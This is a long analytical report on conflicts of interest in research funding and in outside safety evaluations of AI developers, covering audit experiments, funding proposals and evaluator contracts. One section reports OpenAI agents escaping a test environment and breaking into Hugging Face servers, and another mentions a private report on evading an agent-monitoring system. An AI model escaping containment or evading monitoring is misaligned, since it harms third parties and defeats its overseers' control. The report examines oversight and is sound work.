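Counting employers instead of funders makes industry look much more prominent. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing and found that 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68 per cent of papers came entirely from company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities.

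The two studies can give such different totals because a paper by a company's own scientists may thank no outside funder. Gnewuch and Ruas could then have counted it as unfunded, which would blur their comparison. Bosten and Kleinberg avoid this problem, but they treat every academic's company affiliation as a conflict of interest by definition, without claiming that it changed what anyone wrote. The main conferences in their field did not require authors to declare such conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a simple statement to the submission form.

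### Undeclared ties in social media research

Journals with disclosure rules do not necessarily do much better. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had been employed or funded by Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, or had written papers with those companies' employees, within the three to five years that each journal's rules covered.

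They found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles. A reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 per cent of cases. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had at least one author with a tie.

Some of these authors may have broken the rules innocently. The most common tie was a joint publication with a company employee, possibly on an unrelated subject, and a scientist might not think of a co-author at Microsoft as an interest to declare. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie, so the 49 per cent is not the share of authors who took company money. The names of those with ties appeared on half the articles because most articles have several authors and because these scientists published more often in these journals.

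The best-connected 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had an industry tie. Editors and reviewers had ties less often than these authors did, at 34 per cent of the academic editors and about 30 per cent of the few peer reviewers whose names were public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that one article in five was free of industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less reliable than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the ones who agreed to be named.

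When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public data showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so the real number of ties is probably higher. Other researchers cannot check the count directly because the team withheld its data to protect the individuals in it.

Industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms behave. Articles with ties received about twice as much attention from scientists, journalists and policymakers. A policymaker who read only the most prominent work would therefore learn more about users' mistakes than about platform design.

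Industrial selection would produce this result, but it would also occur if platform researchers avoided company money or if companies had more useful data on what people share. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or supported scientists whose interests already suited the companies.

### The comparison missing from AI safety

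None of these four studies compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded safety evaluations of the same AI models. They count industry ties, citations and research topics, which doesn't show whether funded researchers report more favorable results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest, but they leave bias in the findings to future research.

An AI version of the Cochrane review would collect evaluations of the same version of a model, some paid for by the developer and some not. People who did not know the funder would judge whether each report was favourable. This would be harder than in medicine because developers often give the evaluators they work with better access to the model.

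Suppose that evaluators with deep access find a serious flaw 60 per cent of the time, and evaluators with only public access find one 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the developer pays everyone in the first group, which leads a third of those who find a flaw to leave it out of their reports. Funded reports would then mention a flaw 40 per cent of the time and independent reports 30 per cent, so the funded evaluators would look tougher despite these omissions. A fair comparison would have to match evaluators by access as well as by model.

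Favourable results are also harder to define in AI safety research than in drug research. A drug company gains nothing from a finding that its drug causes heart attacks, but a report that an AI model is very good at finding security holes may both worry regulators and impress customers. Researchers would have to decide in advance which findings helped the developer, perhaps by looking separately at what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

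Following the same people over time would avoid some of these problems. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. If an evaluator's reports became less critical soon after her first contract, her natural ability could not explain the change, although something she learned from working with the developer might.

### Are technology companies like tobacco companies?

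The Grey Hoodie Project's name refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that tobacco companies funded universities to appear socially responsible, influence the universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions, and find sympathetic academics. They look for signs that money from technology companies could serve the same purposes.

Some of the parallels Abdalla and Abdalla draw between the tobacco and technology industries are persuasive. When cigarette makers set up their research committee in 1954, they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to protect public health. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, which brought companies together with universities and campaign groups to study AI's effects on society. Access Now, a human rights organisation,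 later left, saying it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects.

Other parallels have little support beyond the resemblance itself. Facebook's chief executive apologised to Congress after a scandal and promised independent research, but honest companies also apologise and fund research. The tobacco committee was deceptive because of what the companies privately knew and intended. Abdalla and Abdalla have no archive that could show the same of technology companies. They say they cannot prove intent, and argue that funding distorts research whether anyone intends it or not.

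They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for its effect on readers. Academics who saw early drafts could not understand how funding might influence them, and took the possibility more seriously at the mention of cigarettes. The comparison may have been a good way to teach the idea, but readers' disgust at the tobacco industry is not evidence about another industry.

Companies that build AI differ from cigarette makers in an important way, because they also fund research into the dangers of their own products. Amazon, for example, joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. A developer that pays people to look for faults in its models is at least funding research on the right question, whereas the people who controlled the tobacco industry's research money, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous.

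A company can fund research on some dangers and neglect others. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that researchers have reduced fairness to a mathematical problem, which a company can solve by adjusting its product. The question of whether police should use the product at all is less convenient for the company. To determine how much this selection matters, one would need to know which proposals companies turned down, but the published studies include only research that was funded.

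The other common objection is that companies want to fund and hire the best researchers, who would have published widely cited work anyway. This could easily explain the higher citation counts that Gnewuch and Ruas found, and perhaps part of the concentration of ties in social media research. But however the ties arose, if nearly all the most prominent researchers have them, a government appointing an expert panel has to choose between experienced people with a conflict of interest and independent people with less experience.

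The medical evidence counts strongly against the claim, sometimes made by defenders of industry funding, that peer review would catch biased work. Barnes and Bero found that reviews of passive smoking differed by their authors' ties even after controlling for peer review, and many of the trials behind the Cochrane figures had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Google itself has argued that funding matters, questioning a campaign group's criticisms on the ground that Oracle, a rival, had paid for the group's work.

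Drug companies are a better analogy for AI developers than tobacco companies are. Like AI developers, they make products that are often useful, do much of the best research on those products, and control data that outsiders depend on. Many tests of an AI model are impossible without its developer's agreement, whereas researchers could study lung cancer without a cigarette maker's permission. Careful methods did not prevent bias in drug trials, which suggests also looking for bias in the choice of question, the choice of comparison and the results that go unpublished.

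## Experiments on paid auditors, gifts and disclosure

Researchers can test whether payment changes an inspector's report by deciding at random who hires and pays the inspector. In the experiment most relevant to AI evaluation, in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected often falsely reported clean readings. When people outside the factories chose, paid and checked the auditors, most of the false reporting stopped and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Laboratory studies suggest that bias is harder to remove when people have sincerely come to believe whatever suits the side they work for.

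### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The system's rules included safeguards, some of which people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required their members to hold degrees in relevant sciences. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although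 a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in a study of 473 factories, mostly in textiles, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

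The factories under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

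### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were above it.

Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. An auditor who makes up a reading has a good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. If the readings had clustered there because factories were aiming just below the limit to save money on filters, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

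Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the back-check readings at factories under the old rules complied with the limits. Auditors reported a compliance rate 28.8 percentage points higher. Under the new rules this gap was 23.4 points smaller, at about 5 points. The reform removed roughly four fifths of the false compliance, though some auditors still appeared to be reporting convenient numbers.

About three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and those factories may have been unusually dirty. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factories that failed to report, the reduction in false compliance was 19 points instead of 23.4. That reduction is still large, but the adjustment can account only for characteristics the researchers knew about.

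About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at factories that discharged without further treatment. The legal limit was 30, but the average back-check reading at these factories was 191, so even a large improvement could leave a factory far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

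The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reason to think those readings were real, since other samples from the same factories were also far above average. Still, the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

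The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator acted on readings over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees, back-checks and accuracy bonuses as a package. Their sample of 473 factories was too small to assign each part separately and still expect to detect its effect. The experiment therefore does not prove that central payment works on its own.

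A number of audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new rules. Better firms joining the reform therefore can't explain the change. The extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

There is also some evidence that the bonuses and back-checks worked. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to other factories. The timing suggests that the bonuses caused the rise, but all the auditors in the reform became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season might explain it. Later, auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if another of their clients under those rules had recently been back-checked,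 probably because they realised that invented readings could now be caught there too. Duflo and colleagues present the back-check finding as tentative.

The rest of the case for the package is economic reasoning. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when the readings are occasionally checked. If nobody checks them, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or take a bribe. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to do the measurements will not do them. This reasoning is persuasive, but a cheaper reform with only two or three of the parts might have worked nearly as well.

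Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the auditors and the people checking them would have more time to start colluding.

### Bias that people believe

Many of the false readings in Gujarat look deliberate, and the firms involved could report more accurately when their incentives changed. Evaluators can also misjudge the evidence sincerely. Psychologists have tested this by assigning people a side and then asking what they privately think.

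In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) linked participants to either the buyer or the seller of a company, then asked them to value it. Participants' valuations favoured their own side, even when they gave private estimates and could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their biased figures.

An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's may therefore reduce sincere bias less than it reduces fabrication. An auditor who makes up a reading knows that a back-check could expose it, whereas someone who believes a biased valuation sees no reason to correct it. Preventing the attachment may work better, which is a reason for caution about embedding evaluators in a developer, even if somebody else pays them. However, the experiment used only a brief exercise. Professional evaluators' training and reputations might make them more careful, while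 months of contact might make them more attached.

Gifts can also influence people who have no contractual obligation to the giver. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) had participants choose between two sellers' products on behalf of somebody else. A small gift from one seller made participants favour that seller, especially when the other person bore the cost. They did so even though they understood why they had received the gift. Early access to a model or free computing time might affect an AI evaluator in the same way, although the experiment tested neither.

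### When disclosure backfires

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

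Advisers with the second kind of incentive suggested higher values, and they exaggerated more when participants knew about the incentive. They may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and may also have expected participants to discount their advice. Participants did discount it, but not enough, and they ended up with less money than participants who didn't know about the incentive.

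A later study, *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), qualifies this result. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them refused it because they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Disclosure therefore seems more useful when people can avoid the conflict than when they can't.

An AI evaluator can sometimes avoid a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares in a developer or turning down consulting work. An evaluation firm whose only possible customers are a few developers can't avoid one without closing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of evaluators' financial ties and limits on those ties, such as barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit. The experiments support using both registers and limits, since a register may discourage evaluators from acquiring ties but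 is a poor way to correct the advice of those who keep them.

The two disclosure experiments measured only how a warning affected an adviser and their client, so neither counts against publishing evaluators' contracts. In the coin experiment the adviser's part ended once the advice was given, whereas journalists, rivals and regulators can question the terms of a published contract. Publication also helps researchers compare funded and unfunded evaluations.

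### Proposals for paying and checking AI evaluators

Three recent proposals would reduce developers' influence over the people who evaluate their models. Each includes some, but not all, of the measures tested in the Gujarat experiment.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Closest part of the Gujarat package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A pool of money raised for the study | Engineering colleges, by repeating a fifth of the readings | All of it |
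| Koivula and Tlaie | An independent fund | Mainly developers, through the fund | A second reviewer and, later, accreditation bodies | Outside choice and central payment |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Not settled | Not settled | An oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials | Repeat audits |
| Kalkar and colleagues | A fund administrator, after evaluators bid | Companies, through a compulsory levy | An oversight body, partly through random reviews | Outside choice, central payment and random checks |

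In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. They estimate this would be about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money.

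The main thing the Gujarat experiment did not test is a central pool financed by the companies being audited. The factories had no contribution to withdraw when an audit went badly, but a developer that contributes tens of millions of dollars to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave. The non-profit might then avoid assessors who upset large contributors, even though no contributor had chosen or paid an assessor directly.

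Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, and to gain formal accreditation once suitable standards exist. Gujarat already had a three-year limit and certified auditors, but false reporting was routine while factories chose and paid the auditors. Rotation and accreditation may still help in other ways, such as by keeping out incompetent assessors.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the contributions compulsory, which would remove the threat of withdrawal. Their fund administrator would collect the money and assign evaluators, and a company could object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This is the closest of the three proposals to the Gujarat reform.

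The proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in how it chooses evaluators. They would bid for each job by submitting a testing plan, and the administrator would choose among qualified bidders by rotation or competition. This makes sense for AI, because a specialist in cyber-attacks may know little about tutoring software, whereas any certified audit team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants. But bidding would give evaluators a reason to please the administrator. If the administrator came under political pressure to be strict, or to avoid delaying popular products, evaluators could tailor their reports to suit it. Random selection from a list of qualified evaluators would reduce this risk where the list was long enough.

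Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures, since that could reward false alarms. Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with a second measurement. Kalkar and colleagues propose no direct equivalent, but evaluators whose work did well in quality reviews would be more likely to receive future assignments. That may provide a similar incentive if reviewers repeat some of the tests. The incentive would be weaker if reviewers mainly confirmed that the evaluator had followed the plan and documented any changes, because a biased evaluator can do both.

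*Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend a payment model, citing too little evidence on the alternatives. It lists options including levies, funds run by regulators and payment by insurers, and calls for progress by the end of 2026. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer loses money only on harm its policy covers, so it could reasonably neglect dangers for which nobody will be able to claim. No experiment described here tested payment by insurers.

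Its proposals for checking auditors are more specific. An independent body, modelled on the one that has overseen auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal, would set standards, inspect work and withdraw accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Such repeat audits are the nearest equivalent to a Gujarat back-check, and tentative evidence from factories under the old rules suggests that even occasional checks can change behaviour. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which might gain business from wider auditing but would also be subject to these inspections.

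### Checking a judgement that has no meter

In the Gujarat back-checks, an engineering college measured the same pollutant at the same place as the auditor, using the same method. If an auditor repeatedly reported less pollution than the college found, the regulator had good reason to suspect the auditor. Many questions about AI safety can't be checked this way because there is no comparable measurement to repeat.

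Some AI evaluations produce results that a second laboratory could check. The test of the CV ranker in the first section, for example, measured how often a trivial edit moved a candidate by more than five places. A second laboratory could run the same edited CVs through the same version, with enough repeats to allow for random variation, and see whether it also found that 4 per cent of edits did so. This could work even better than a pollution back-check, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change between visits.

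It is much harder to back-check a claim that a developer's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or that its managers take warnings seriously. Two competent evaluators might disagree because they tried different attacks or weighed the same interviews differently. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating requirements that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable methods. For the second group, evaluators would have to say that no validated method exists.

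Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could do harm in such cases, because an evaluator would earn more by predicting the checker's opinion than by reporting an unusual concern. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the evaluator and checker came from the same small professional circle. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many AI evaluators share social networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. For example, a second laboratory could have confirmed Robert Kehoe's lead measurements if it had used the same contaminated chemicals.

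When there is no independent measurement to check evaluators' reports against, one option is to create cases with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work. An oversight body could plant a fault in a copy of a model and send it to several evaluators without telling them. Those who missed it might be careless, badly equipped or too lenient, and repeated trials could help to show which. The method would not show whether evaluators catch faults that nobody had thought to plant, and an evaluator who learned to recognise the test copies could behave well only on those.

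AI evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models, and a central fund would not change this if the developer still controlled access. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report insufficient evidence, so that a company could not obtain a pass by withholding information. The Gujarat experiment tested neither measure.

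Factories under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Developers can similarly prepare for an evaluation by training a model on tests they have seen before, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they promise not to keep or train on an evaluator's questions. Unannounced tests of the public version would help, but would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

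The Gujarat regulator could already close a factory or cut off its electricity, so accurate audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up. Factories slightly above the limit rarely faced severe penalties and changed little. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators would supply evidence and leave decisions to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. A developer would have a similar reason to fix a fault if any of these was likely to respond by delaying a release, imposing a fine or cancelling a contract.

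## Contracts and money: the terms on which outsiders evaluate AI developers

Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model have to agree with its developer on which systems they may examine, whom they may question and what they may publish. Developers often keep a redaction right, the power to remove information from the report before publication. In 2025 OpenAI could approve the entire text of an outside review. By October 2026 Anthropic had given up that power over one evaluator, though not over others. Evaluators admit that wanting to keep developers' cooperation has affected how they write, but none of their published notes records that this changed a conclusion.

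### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, is involved in most of the arrangements whose terms are public. The notes on independence in some of its reports are the best evidence of what evaluators agree to.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to see whether a malicious user could make it dangerous in biology or hacking. METR reviewed their method under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI's guidelines also set the scope of the review. The company would consider suggestions for drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or for further tests if its staff could carry them out in 14 working days with data they could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also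 covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. They disagreed mainly over OpenAI's criteria for classing a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it would not share them. OpenAI's power of approval did not stop METR from publishing this complaint in October 2025. However, METR's discussion of the criteria had also compared the published research with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. Readers know that a passage was removed, but not whether it was trivial or showed that OpenAI had changed its account of the thresholds.

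In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This time OpenAI's communications department and its lawyers both had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential information, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

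This warning matters because METR's main conclusions depended on private information. METR considered its own scores for the model unreliable, so it relied partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied. It was also somewhat reassured by the incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI had disclosed to it, reasoning that a company able to catch these would probably catch worse ones. That argument is sensible if OpenAI shared a fair selection of incidents, but an evaluator working through remote access to a model can do little to check whether it did.

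### Companies that could leave without explanation

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could start running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without anyone's knowledge. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. They had no right to approve the final report and saw a draft only a week before METR planned to publish it.

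The companies did have the right to withdraw without explanation at any point before they approved the use of their private information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results left after receiving them privately, the public would see a report on four companies without learning that two had left. The report could be accurate in every sentence and still make the industry look safer than it was. METR does not say that any company left, but under these terms readers would not expect to be told if one had.

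Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without notice.

METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the right to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

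Editors routinely cut weak and marginal claims, so the omissions may have done no harm. It would be more worrying if METR had held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, and its note does not rule this out. The missing comparisons are probably a greater loss, because a regulator with few staff, or a customer choosing between models, would want to know which company was the most careless.

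### Six days on site

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a safety non-profit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI.

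The original plan was for two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that the investigators made three visits and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last, after they had pointed out gaps. Six days were still not enough to read everything, so the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

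Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. But they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, as Reuters reports. By contrast, METR had made no changes of tone to the Sol evaluation two months earlier. Wijk and colleagues also said that they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this worry influenced their drafting and redactions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

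METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer, with one researcher each. OpenAI gave them access to internal code and some technical staff, but accompanied them on site and did not let its devices leave the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

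Such a report explains how to evade the monitoring, which is a good security reason to keep it private. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, but no regulator was a party to this arrangement.

### A consulting firm as evaluator

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to follow. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

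Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. Under an earlier partnership, about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained to use Anthropic's model Claude, and the two companies planned joint products for banks, healthcare and government, according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*. A report that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales, whatever Faculty earns from the evaluation. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. One difference is that Accenture made a comparable deal with OpenAI, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone. That may protect Faculty from one customer's anger, but it gives Accenture an interest in the success of the whole industry.

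No one has accused Faculty of softening its findings, and in October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

### The argument over publication

The September promises did not specify who would decide what counted as a trade secret. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people whom Reuters did not name. One of them said that three days later, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

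Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information but did not want approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

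These replies are compatible with much of what the unnamed sources said. Reuters saw an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. A company that gives up the right to approve the text can still remove a damaging finding if it is free to call the evidence confidential. Much therefore depends on how narrowly the contract defines "confidential" and whether the evaluator may tell readers about a redaction it thinks unjustified.

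More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some signatories are evaluators, who would benefit from stronger terms.

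### Three dismissals

OpenAI said on 1 October that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, and that the case involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly gave confidential information to a safety organisation.

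The three fired researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

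OpenAI answered on 9 October in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, but did not say what the breach was. It also said it agreed with their letter on the need to keep models open to monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

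Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was part of the dispute, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for firing them. The three say in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the disagreement may partly be about what was sensitive. A company that admits outsiders has to enforce some confidentiality rules. But OpenAI has published no evidence of a breach, and outsiders can't check either account.

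Evaluators may suffer whichever account is true. An OpenAI engineer who knows about a problem now has reason to worry about how the company will view a frank conversation with METR. The three dismissed employees wrote that their dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. They have a personal stake in that claim and, unlike at Boeing, there is no staff survey to check it against.

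### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact narrowly defined kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may question a redaction publicly, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

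Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues studying the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may matter as much as the computers, since the doubts that Boeing's authorised representatives had never reached the regulator.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

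It is reasonable to try out an evaluator on a small job before showing it everything. But this means SecureBio must satisfy Anthropic, the company it is judging, to get more access. Anthropic may give evaluators more access because they are careful with secrets, competent or agreeable, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Favoring the agreeable ones would work much like industrial selection.

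Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. METR has similar daily contact with the company but not the same authority, because it is there by invitation and a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September.

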